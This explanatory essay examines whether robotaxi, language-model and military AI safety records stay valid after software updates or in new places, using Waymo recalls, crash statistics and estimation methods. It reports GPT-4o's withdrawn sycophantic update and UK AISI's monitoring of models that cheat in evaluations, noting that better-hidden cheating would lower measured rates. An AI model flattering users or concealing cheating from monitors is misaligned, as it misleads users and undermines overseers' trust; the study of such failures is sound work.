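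Liu and colleagues would rather estimate the crash rate before a large-scale release. They simulate traffic in which other drivers behave dangerously more often than they really do, then give each crash less weight to correct for this. If the simulator makes a dangerous lane change 1,000 times more common, a crash that follows counts as one-thousandth of a crash. A developer could then estimate the crash rate of every new version without waiting years for deaths on the road. But the estimate would leave out any danger the simulator can't produce.

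## How much software updates change behavior in practice

A record pooled across versions keeps most of its value as evidence if updates rarely make a system worse and seldom make it much worse. Littlewood and Strigini argued that nothing in principle limits the harm from a bad fix, but only data can show how often bad fixes happen. Researchers have counted them in operating systems for decades. For driverless cars, the best public evidence is in recall filings. For language models, it comes from a withdrawn update and from tests that researchers repeated on different versions.

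### Repairs to conventional software

In the classic study *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM examined whether customers should install fixes for faults that others had reported or wait until a fault caused trouble on their own machines. He assumed that each fault caused failures at random, at its own rate. Most of the benefit of installing fixes early came from a few faults that caused failures often, and customers found those soon after release. For most faults found after hundreds of months of combined use, he thought the typical customer would do better to wait.

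A rough calculation shows how repairing a rare fault can make software less reliable. Littlewood and Strigini, drawing on Adams's data, described faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years. Capers Jones, a software-quality analyst quoted in *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), estimated that about 7% of repairs add a new defect, rising above 20% in very complex, badly structured programs. If a repair removes a 5,000-year fault but has a 7% chance of adding another, it does harm on average whenever the new fault would cause a failure more often than once in 350 years.

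Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, examined repairs to Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system that had been in development for 12 years. Of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release, 15% to 24% were wrong and affected users. Among fixes for bugs that depend on the timing of parallel tasks, 39% were wrong. These figures are higher than Jones's partly because they include repairs that left some of the original fault in place, which may do no new harm. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, studied cases where a programmer repaired something that an earlier change had broken, and the repair broke something else.

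These rates are all per repair, and a release usually contains many repairs. If each repair has a 7% chance of introducing a defect, a release with ten independent repairs has a 52% chance of containing at least one new defect, and a release with 50 has a 97% chance. So almost every large release adds faults, but most large programs don't get worse with every release, because most new faults are rare or minor and the release removes others. The rate of bad fixes therefore doesn't measure how often a whole release is less safe than the one before, especially when a company tests each release as a unit before it reaches the road.

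### Four Waymo recalls

When a company recalls a vehicle or its software in the United States, it describes the defect to NHTSA in a standard filing. Waymo submitted these four filings in 2025 and 2026, and they give the company's own account of each defect.

| Filed | What the cars did | Events described | Software covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | 16 collisions, no injuries | Everything before the release of November 7, 2024 |
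| December 2025 | Drove on while a school bus was still signaling them to stop | 12 citations, no collisions | Releases from August 20, 2025 until that of November 5 |
| May 2026 | Slowed but didn't stop for floodwater on faster roads | 1 | Everything before April 20, 2026 |
| July 2026 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | At least 13 | Everything up to May 19, 2026 |

Only the school-bus filing identifies a particular update as the cause. The other three cover software going back to March 2022, which suggests long-standing weaknesses, although a company may also define a recall broadly to be safe.

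In the barrier case, updates seem to have helped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists collisions from December 2022 to December 2024. Waymo says such collisions became much less likely with a new release, which reached the whole fleet by December 26, 2024. The last listed collision happened on December 11, while the release was still rolling out. The filing doesn't give collision rates before and after the release, so readers can't check the size of the improvement.

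Waymo responded to the flooding problem by changing the operational profile. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and kept driving at reduced speed. Waymo had no final remedy when it filed the report, but on the day of the event it had further restricted when and where its cars could drive, to keep them off fast roads that might be flooded. That probably made the fleet safer. But the miles driven since then were in easier conditions, so anyone who pooled them with earlier miles would credit the software with an improvement that came from the restrictions.

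The 13 construction-zone events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) happened on only three days. Six were in Phoenix, five of them on April 19, and seven cars made the same kind of mistake in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. Events this clustered can't count as 13 independent trials. The filing also shows that a remedy can fix only part of a problem. After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars noticed and responded to closures. In May, cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane because they prioritized avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and released new software in June.

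### How an update taught cars to pass school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's software also had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The release of August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, which created a conflict between the two rules. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car waiting for a school bus could now classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road.

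Proponents of the strict view warn about this kind of failure. The engineers had changed the prediction method, and an older feature they hadn't changed began to cause violations. An assessor who kept the old evidence for every unchanged part of the software would have kept the evidence for that feature too.

Waymo's own monitoring helped catch the problem. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first event that Waymo later linked to the fault happened on September 22. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in the number of stopped buses its cars were passing and found the cause. On October 30, the company decided to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule. It went out in stages from November 5 and reached the last cars on November 17, eight weeks after the first event.

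People outside the company could also see this fault. NHTSA opened its investigation on October 17 because of media reports, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), and cameras on the school buses in Austin recorded every car that passed them. Few driving errors have independent observers like these, so a similar fault involving cyclists at junctions, for example, could last longer before anyone outside the company noticed.

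We can't tell from one bad release how common bad releases are. If Waymo had made 30 releases and only this one had been unacceptable, the chance that the next would be unacceptable could be as high as 15% at 95% confidence, compared with 10% if all 30 had been acceptable. The filings don't give the number of releases or how many had undiscovered faults.

### Whether the fix worked

The Austin school district thought at first that a software update hadn't changed how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses. In a letter dated November 20, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district's lawyers counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo wrote on November 5 that updates were in place. But the videos of those 19 violations end on November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations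 involving Waymo vehicles*, and some cars didn't get the fix until November 17, so the five later violations may have involved cars that still had the old software.

Later violations are harder to explain that way. The district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. With about three weeks of holidays excluded, the five new violations average 0.9 per school week, down from 1.5. Even if the fix had made no difference, there would be about a one-in-five chance of seeing five or fewer. The Austin count therefore shows that violations continued, but not whether the fix reduced them.

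At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had stopped correctly and then acted on a wrong answer, so fixing the rule about blocking buses would have made no difference. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. Human drivers break this law often, and Waymo says it considered how often before deciding on a recall, but the filing gives no figures.

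Some violations may also predate the faulty release. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026), and Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the fault. If its cars already passed some buses illegally in the spring, the August update worsened an existing problem that would remain after the new fault was removed. Waymo seems to have recognized that more work was needed, since in December it collected data on Austin's buses, apparently to help its cars recognize their signals, The Texas Tribune (2026) reports. A school district official told the paper that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

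Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy had been adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after November 17, 2025. That majority is hard to interpret without the total number of incidents and the period they cover. Suppose the count covers 9 school weeks with the faulty release and 36 since the fix. A bare majority after the fix would mean that the weekly rate had fallen by about three-quarters, while a 90% majority would mean that it had more than doubled. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

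### What the crash record showed

The fault did not show up in the crash counts that Waymo compares with those of human drivers, because the violations caused no collisions. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% at 170 million miles, soon after the episode, and the same at 271 million. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer again pointed to the crash record, saying that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That figure can be correct even though the cars were breaking a law that protects children.

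The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the fault was harmless. With no collisions in 12 known violations, the chance of hitting someone during each violation could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. The real chance was surely far lower because the cars could still detect pedestrians and brake for them, but that conclusion relies on knowing how the cars work rather than on the collision record.

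In this episode, an update changed the cars' behavior in a way that mattered, but the injury rate over the following months didn't visibly move. A company can therefore still use the pooled record to argue that its updates haven't raised the overall injury rate much, but not that they haven't introduced dangerous behavior.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that the new version was too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI thought this was partly because it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

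The update had passed its tests. OpenAI's automated evaluations didn't measure flattery, and its instructions to human testers covered tone and style but didn't specifically mention flattery. Some testers said the model felt slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because trial users preferred it to the previous version, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

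More users in the trial would not have helped. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the company could have measured their preferences as precisely as it wanted. But people tend to enjoy flattery, so the model's flattery probably improved its score, much as a car that fails to see pedestrians can have a better hard-braking record because it brakes hard less often.

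The case shows that an update can change a model's behavior across a huge range of conversations at once, and that a developer can miss the change before release. It is little evidence of how often this happens. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, notes that GPT-4o had received five major updates by then. If one of those five was bad enough to withdraw, the underlying rate could be anywhere from 1% to 66% (90% confidence interval).

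### Changed behavior and lost ability

An earlier dispute was about what should count as a model getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. In the paper's first edition, accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, and the share of programming answers that would run exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%.

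Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that GPT-4's behavior had changed but that the tests didn't show a loss of ability. The original prime test used only prime numbers. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Neither was really checking the numbers, so the score depended on which answer the model favored. In the programming test, the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running directly but were easy to remove.

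Narayanan and Kapoor were right about ability, which matters for judging whether the technology is in decline, but a reliability demonstration concerns behavior under a particular operational profile. If a company's software had fed GPT-4's answers straight into another program, its failure rate on problems like these would have risen from 48% to 90%. Someone reading the answers on a screen would hardly have noticed the change. The same update can therefore invalidate one customer's operating record but not another's, and the developer may not know which customers it has affected.

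### Testing each version for a known fault

A developer that knows which fault to look for, such as cheating, can test every new version for it directly. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating in an evaluation when it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules forbid. The institute uses a language model to read each model's reasoning and actions and flag such cases. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. A new version that hid its cheating better would have a lower measured rate even if it cheated just as often.

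If the behavior is common enough, such a test can be short. Suppose one version cheats in 1% of runs and the next cheats in 10%. In 100 runs, the old version would cheat about once and the new one about ten times. An alarm set to go off at four or more cheating runs would catch the new version about 99% of the time, and would go off about 2% of the time if nothing had changed. A developer can run such a test on every version before release, but only for behaviors it has thought to test for, and OpenAI hadn't thought to test for flattery.

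### Crash counts by version

For cars, the missing evidence is a table of versions showing how many miles each one drove and how many crashes it had. Suppose a fleet has used 20 versions for 50 million miles each. At Waymo's overall rate, each would have about 34 injury crashes. If all the versions were equally safe, the counts would differ only by chance, and their variance would be about 34 as well. If the true rates varied between versions with a standard deviation of 20%, the variance would be

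34 + (0.2 × 34)² ≈ 80

A standard test on the 20 counts would detect a spread that large about 85% of the time. If a company's counts varied no more than chance would produce, it would have good evidence that its updates hardly affect the injury rate, and a strong case for pooling its miles.

Cars running different versions also drive in different places and at different times, so the table would have to separate those effects from the effect of the software. Gradual releases make this easier. While Waymo was rolling out the school-bus fix, some cars had the new software and others still had the old. If a company chose at random which cars to update first, it could compare the two versions in the same cities during the same weeks.

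In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to report the software version involved in each school bus incident and the number of times each car had met a stopped school bus. This is close to the data needed to calculate a failure rate for each version, but NHTSA didn't ask Waymo to divide the encounters by version. With that breakdown, if one version had 300 encounters without a violation, that would show, at 95% confidence, that it illegally passes fewer than one stopped bus in 100, and 3,000 would show fewer than one in 1,000.

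The same table would be of little use for deaths, because nearly every entry would be a zero or a one.

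## Whether a record from one place or test range predicts another

Even if a company never updated its software, its cars' failure rate could change when they started driving somewhere new. The overall rate would then be a mixture:

p = (1 − w) · p_old + w · p_new

Here p_old is the failure rate per mile in familiar conditions, p_new is the rate in new ones, and w is the share of miles driven in new conditions. Suppose one mile in 10,000 is driven in new conditions, and the car has a fatal failure in one of every 1,000 such miles. Those miles alone add 0.0001 × 0.001 deaths per mile, or 10 per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate. A billion earlier miles without a death would not lower that figure, because none of them tested the new conditions.

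A tester who knows what the new condition is can learn about it in relatively few miles. To show that it adds no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the tester needs about 27,500 miles in that condition without a death. A fleet in ordinary service would have to drive 275 million miles to accumulate that many, but a test track or simulator can supply them directly. Neither helps with conditions that nobody has thought of, and estimating how often those will occur is a separate problem, known as missing mass.

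A new mix of familiar situations is less dangerous than an unfamiliar situation. The failure rate is the sum, over all situations, of how often each occurs multiplied by how likely the car is to fail in it. If no situation becomes more than k times as common, the total can't rise more than k-fold. Waymo's injury crash rate is less than a fifth of the human benchmark, so the cars could lose their whole advantage in a new city only if some dangerous situation were more than five times as common there. This argument gives no limit for a situation missing from the old record, because its recorded frequency is zero and no multiple of zero is a positive number.

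### The same fleet in four cities

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's figure of 68% fewer crashes comes from a study that also compares cities. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 federal reports on automated cars from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or involved a person driving, and two that had no usable description, which left 736. They judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes, and counted both as "yes" to avoid undercounting. Driverless Waymos accounted for 64 of these crashes.

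| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

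In Austin, Waymo's cars had a slightly higher crash rate than human drivers, but they had only two crashes in 555,000 miles, and neither injured anyone. The 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so the true rate could be an eighth of the human rate or nearly four times as high. At Waymo's rate in the other three cities, the cars would have averaged 0.7 crashes over the Austin miles and had two or more about 15% of the time, so chance alone could explain the Austin result.

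Other explanations are possible. Waymo began driverless service in Austin only in 2024, so its engineers had less experience with the city's roads. The human rate covers the whole urban area, while Waymo served only part of it, and crashes may be more common in that part for everyone. The result also depends on how the researchers interpreted two short descriptions. If they had judged one of the crashes too minor to report, Waymo's rate would have been about half the human one.

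Most of the gap between Phoenix and San Francisco comes from the human drivers, so it is weaker evidence that the record doesn't transfer than its larger number of crashes suggests. Human drivers' recorded crash rate is nearly twice as high in Phoenix, where the police reporting threshold was $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California. The San Francisco benchmark also includes Oakland and other places outside Waymo's service area. If Waymo's true crash rate were the same in all four cities, chance would produce differences as large as those in the table about 30% of the time.

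That doesn't show that the rates are equal, because San Francisco's could be anywhere from 16% below Phoenix's to 2.4 times as high. The difference would matter to a company planning a new service. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to cities Waymo enters later, or to other companies.

The results may not apply to other roads in the same cities either. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways during the study, although 22% of human crashes in these areas happened on them. The company's July 2026 recall concerned cars driving at speed into freeway construction zones. That fault could not have shown up in the study's 50 million miles, because none of them were on freeways, so w was zero and p_new for freeways was unknown.

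The uncertainty about Austin, at least, was temporary. The fleet would need to drive about 3 million miles in Austin to distinguish Waymo's rate in the other cities from Austin's human rate with 95% confidence and 80% power. Waymo reports 10.7 million miles there by the end of 2025.

### Pricing a city before the first mile

An insurer can't wait for those miles, because it has to set a price before the service opens. Conservative Bayesian inference would let it reuse the record from other cities, but only if someone could state their confidence that the new city was no more dangerous. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a June 2026 paper by Doyeon Jang, tries to estimate from the data how well one city's record predicts another's. It uses 648 crashes that Waymo reported in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026.

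The starting point is a formula that insurers have used since 1970. A city's estimated crash rate is a weighted average of its own rate and the rate for all cities:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × overall rate, where Z = m / (m + K)

Here m is the number of miles driven in the city. K is larger when a city's rate fluctuates more from one period to the next, and smaller when the cities' underlying rates differ more. Phoenix's own rate of 2.9 crashes per million miles gets a weight, Z, of 0.46, and the overall rate of 5.6 gets the rest, which gives an estimate of 4.4. Austin's weight is only 0.12. These weights imply a K of about 56 million miles, which is how far the fleet would have to drive in a city before that city's own rate counted as much as the overall rate.

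This formula treats every other city as equally relevant. To decide which cities are most relevant to a new one, Jang divided seven cities into hexagons about 460 meters across and described each hexagon by its roads, junctions, population, land use and history of fatal crashes. A small neural network learned to assign each hexagon a position so that hexagons with similar human crash rates were close together. Jang then averaged the positions of each city's hexagons to get a position for the city, and converted the distance between two cities' positions into a similarity score between 0 and 1. Austin scores 0.91 with Phoenix. Boston scores 0.87 with San Francisco, so the forecast for Boston relies mainly on San Francisco.

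Jang tested the method by hiding one city at a time and predicting its crash count from the other three. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true count, so a score closer to zero is better. A model with a single rate for all cities scored −133, and −87 of that came from its poor prediction for Phoenix. Models that allowed cities to differ scored between −28 and −30. Using the learned similarities didn't improve the score, which was −30 with them and −28 when the model treated the cities as interchangeable. In simulations where the similarities did matter, it took about 12 cities for them to reliably outperform a simpler measure of distance.

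So an insurer predicts much better by expecting rates to differ between cities, but can't yet predict whether a new city's rate will be higher or lower. Most of the improvement over using a single rate probably comes from predicting a wide range of outcomes instead of one number.

### How much the mileage estimates matter

The paper's crash rates are less certain than they look. Federal crash reports don't include mileage, so Jang estimated the total mileage for the period from two Waymo announcements and divided it among the cities according to each city's share of all the miles Waymo had ever driven. That gives too many miles to Phoenix, where the service is oldest, and too few to cities where it has grown recently.

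A better split comes from subtracting each city's miles through 2024, which Teoh and colleagues list, from Waymo's totals through 2025. This raises Austin's share of the miles from 6.3% to 8.4%. The last column below applies these 2025 shares to the paper's total of 116 million miles.

| City | Reported crashes | Crashes per million miles, as published | With 2025 mileage shares |
|---|---|---|---|
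| San Francisco | 254 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| Austin | 74 | 10.2 | 7.6 |

Austin no longer stands out, but Phoenix still does. Its crash rate is about half that of the other cities, and there are too many crashes for chance to explain the gap.

The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether Waymo's crash rate varies by city, but the studies count different kinds of crashes. Federal reports include many light bumps. In the earlier data, from several companies, Teoh and colleagues judged 33% of the reported crashes in Phoenix serious enough for a police report, compared with only 13% in Los Angeles. Dense traffic may cause many more scrapes without many more serious crashes. If so, a fleet's record could predict injuries in a new city fairly well even if it predicts scrapes poorly.

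The paper also tries to separate the effects of software versions, with little success. The reports use only three version labels, and one accounts for about 99% of the crashes. That label must cover many releases, probably including both the August 2025 update that led cars to pass school buses and the November fix. Waymo also doesn't publish mileage by version, so a label with few crashes could reflect safer software or software that drove few miles.

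This weakness affects the paper's forecasts for new cities, which are 0.68 crashes per million miles in Miami, 1.18 in Boston and 0.98 in Denver. All three are far below the rate in any city where Waymo already drives, apparently because the formula for a new city leaves out the software version. In the fitted model, the version involved in nearly all the crashes multiplies the rate by about six. Including that factor gives much more plausible rates of roughly 4 for Miami, 7 for Boston and 6 for Denver.

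### Why armed forces test twice

Armed forces faced the problem of changed conditions long before robotaxi companies did, so they test equipment in two ways. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its technical specification. They usually work on a test range and control the conditions, which helps them trace each failure to its cause. In operational testing, typical users try to do their jobs with the system under realistic conditions.

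The mixture formula shows why good results on the range may not hold in the field. Suppose a field radio fails once in 500 hours when engineers test it on the range. Soldiers spend a tenth of their hours using it in conditions the range left out, such as mud or an operator who hasn't slept. In those hours it fails once in 20, and in the rest it still fails once in 500. The overall rate is 0.9/500 + 0.1/20, or one failure in about 147 hours. The engineers' figure was correct for their operational profile, but more hours on the range would have made them more confident in it without bringing it closer to the rate soldiers see.

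The item in an operational test also has to represent what the factory will produce. Technicians may build a prototype by hand from carefully chosen parts and keep adjusting it during the test. If the production line uses cheaper parts or later software, soldiers receive a different version from the one that passed.

A network that resists attack when its designers run it may be easy to break into when a new administrator runs it, so a realistic test needs representative people as well as the right equipment. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires cybersecurity tests during operational testing to use representative users and a representative environment. These can include maintainers, network defenders, the help desk, training and the systems that exchange data with the one being tested.

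Engineers' measurements can be an especially poor substitute for a field trial when the system uses AI. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. An image classifier could correctly label 99% of its test pictures and still be useless to a crew if all its mistakes involve the vehicles they most need to recognize.

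### Military AI that changes after delivery

Testers who run an operational test before full production assume that the system will stay much as it was during the trial, which is a weak assumption for AI. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because their outputs are unpredictable and sensitive to small changes in input. It warns that these problems, together with frequent changes to the system, undermine testers' ability to generalize from particular tests.

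The Department of Defense's main answer is to keep testing as systems change. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testing of AI-enabled systems to keep pace with changes to the model and to continue after troops receive the systems. The program manager must set criteria in advance for when a fielded system needs more testing. Testers must help detect changes in the incoming data promptly and support ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if the system performs badly.

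Testers also keep a set of test data that the developers never see. It must represent real operations, include examples unlike those used in training, and grow over time. The manual suggests measuring how closely the test data match the operational environment, as one possible check on whether a test is adequate. This is nearly an estimate of w, but the manual leaves each test agency to decide how close the match must be.

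Returning to an earlier version is a sensible safeguard, but it doesn't restore the conditions behind that version's record. In war, those conditions may change because opponents adapt to the system. If an opponent discovers that a drone can't recognize trucks under a certain kind of netting, every truck will soon have that netting, and w could rise from one in 10,000 to nearly one. Robotaxis rarely face anyone trying to find and repeat their worst case, but military systems do, so the manual requires trials in which testers attack the AI, for example by feeding it inputs designed to fool it.

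The manual doesn't apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions. The department intends to add them when test procedures mature. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from Congress's auditor, counts 378 AI uses across the department as of February. The uses GAO examined included agentic AI, which usually relies on generative models. The manual's rules for systems that change therefore probably don't cover some of the systems whose behavior is hardest to predict.

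Changes are also likely to come faster. According to *January 9 memoranda set new direction for innovation data and artificial intelligence* (2026), the department's new AI strategy combines continuous testing with rapid model updates. As with robotaxi updates, this approach could work well for common failures but leave too little time between updates to collect evidence about rare ones. GAO reports that as of March 2026 the department planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year.

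The Pentagon's independent operational-test office removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026), so outsiders now have less chance to see how well the tests predict performance in service. Two members of Congress objected in August, saying that one of the office's most important functions is to be open about whether major weapons are safe and effective.

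### Close variants of the same question

For a language model, a different wording or picture can count as a new place. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested how far success on one easy question carries over to similar ones. They wrote 544 prompts in 136 families of four, with each family built around one simple task. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. People find such questions easy, but each family started from a question that at least one of five earlier models had gotten wrong at least once in four tries.

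The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and they got at least one of four attempts right in every prompt family. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants, their average score fell to 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Arithmetic explains part of that fall. A model that is right 97% of the time on each of four independent tries gets all four right only 89% of the time. So the lower score doesn't prove that small changes in a question confuse the models. But a user who sees one correct answer and then relies on the model for similar questions will get wrong answers more often than that first answer suggests.

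Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had found difficult, so the exam doesn't estimate a failure rate in ordinary use. It is closer to a test track, where testers create rare situations on purpose. It can help estimate p_new for a particular kind of task, but a company has to measure w from its own customers. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. A shop whose assistant has handled a million typed questions well should therefore be cautious about letting customers send photographs, even if the model version stays the same, because the assistant's record includes no pictures.

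### Predictions that could turn out wrong

People who think a safety record transfers to a new city and people who think it doesn't can both explain almost any result afterward. The first group can attribute a rise in crashes to harder roads, and the second can say the roads were similar enough if crashes don't rise. A fairer test would have a company publish its prediction before entering the city and someone else score it later.

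The prediction would have to name the software version, the service area, the kind of crash and the number of miles after which it will be scored. Its range would also have to be narrow enough that the result could fall outside it. The pricing paper's 95% interval for Miami runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a 250-fold range that includes every rate Waymo has had in any of the four cities. The logarithmic score that Jang used would penalize such a wide range, because a forecaster who spreads the probability over it gives little to the true result. Scorers could then compare the forecast with a simple baseline, such as assuming that the new city will have the average rate of the existing ones.

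Checking a predicted injury crash rate against the record in a new city is practical. If Waymo's injury crash rate doubled in a new city, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have an 80% chance of detecting the change within about 13 million miles. Waymo would need about 16 months to drive that far at its 2025 pace in Austin. But one city would show little about how well the company predicts. Its crash rates would have to fall within their predicted 90% ranges in 29 new cities in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that the ranges miss no more than 10% of the time.

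Outsiders would need better data to do the scoring. Companies have to report crashes to the federal government but not mileage, and Waymo is the only robotaxi operator that publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its miles by month and location, and to separate driverless miles from supervised ones. David Harkey, who heads IIHS, says the current system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

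Deaths are too rare to test a company's predictions in a single city, because a prediction of none would nearly always come true. The company could instead make separate predictions for the two parts of the mixture. It could list the situations it expects to be new, predict how often its cars will meet each one, and check those predictions within weeks by driving the city with safety drivers. It could then test the car in those situations on a track or in simulation before carrying passengers. If the safety drivers kept meeting situations that weren't on the list, the company would know that its old record covered less of the new city than it had thought.

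## Whether a system that keeps inventing behavior can be sampled at all

Safety drivers who keep meeting situations that aren't on the company's list can estimate the missing mass, which is the probability that the next situation is of a type nobody has recorded. I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate it while trying to break the Enigma cipher. The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If a fleet has met 200 types of situation exactly once in a million miles, its drivers should expect to meet a new type about once every 5,000 miles.

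The method works because types seen once stand in for types not yet seen. Suppose type i turns up in any given mile with probability pᵢ. It stays hidden for n miles with probability (1 − pᵢ)^n, so the expected missing mass is the sum over all types of

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n

The chance that type i turns up exactly once in n miles is n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), which is the type's contribution to the expected missing mass after n − 1 miles. Summed over all types, the estimate's expected value is therefore almost equal to the expected missing mass after n miles, and *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that the bias falls in proportion to 1/n.

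The zero-failure bound covers only one kind of event, which the tester must name beforehand. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) describes a simple extension to k named events, which raises the multiplier at 95% confidence from about 3 to ln(k/0.05). After a million miles without any of 1,000 named events, each could still occur up to 9.9 times per million miles. Together, those limits allow about one event every 100 miles, which is too weak a bound to be useful. Good and Turing's method estimates the combined rate of all unseen types without a list, but it doesn't identify them or show how dangerous they are.

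How dangerous the new types are matters a great deal. In the mixture formula for new conditions, the missing mass is the share of miles that are new. If one new type appears every 5,000 miles, new types alone would add less than the human death rate only if the chance of a death in each encounter stayed below about one in 18,000.

The estimate is least reliable when the missing mass is very small, as a safety engineer wants it to be. A type that occurs on average once in a million miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in a million miles. If no type has appeared exactly once, the estimate is zero. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no method is guaranteed to converge on the missing mass for every possible distribution.

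The answer also depends on how the analyst sorts situations into types. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes two similar-looking scenes, one with a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign and one with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. A car should stop and then continue in the first scene, but wait for the worker in the second. An analyst who files both under "person beside a stop sign" will never count the second as new. But if the analyst records every detail, every mile will be a new type and the estimated missing mass will be 100%.

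### When fixing surprises barely helps

A developer who records each surprise met in driving and fixes it may still be left with many. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) illustrates this with two imaginary cars. Both cars meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Each drives a billion test miles, and its developer fixes every type of surprise it has met. The table adds some figures that follow from Koopman's.

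| | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each type occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Types met during the test | All 100 | About 995 |
| Types met exactly once | Almost none | About 990 |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | About 22 billion | 1.01 million |

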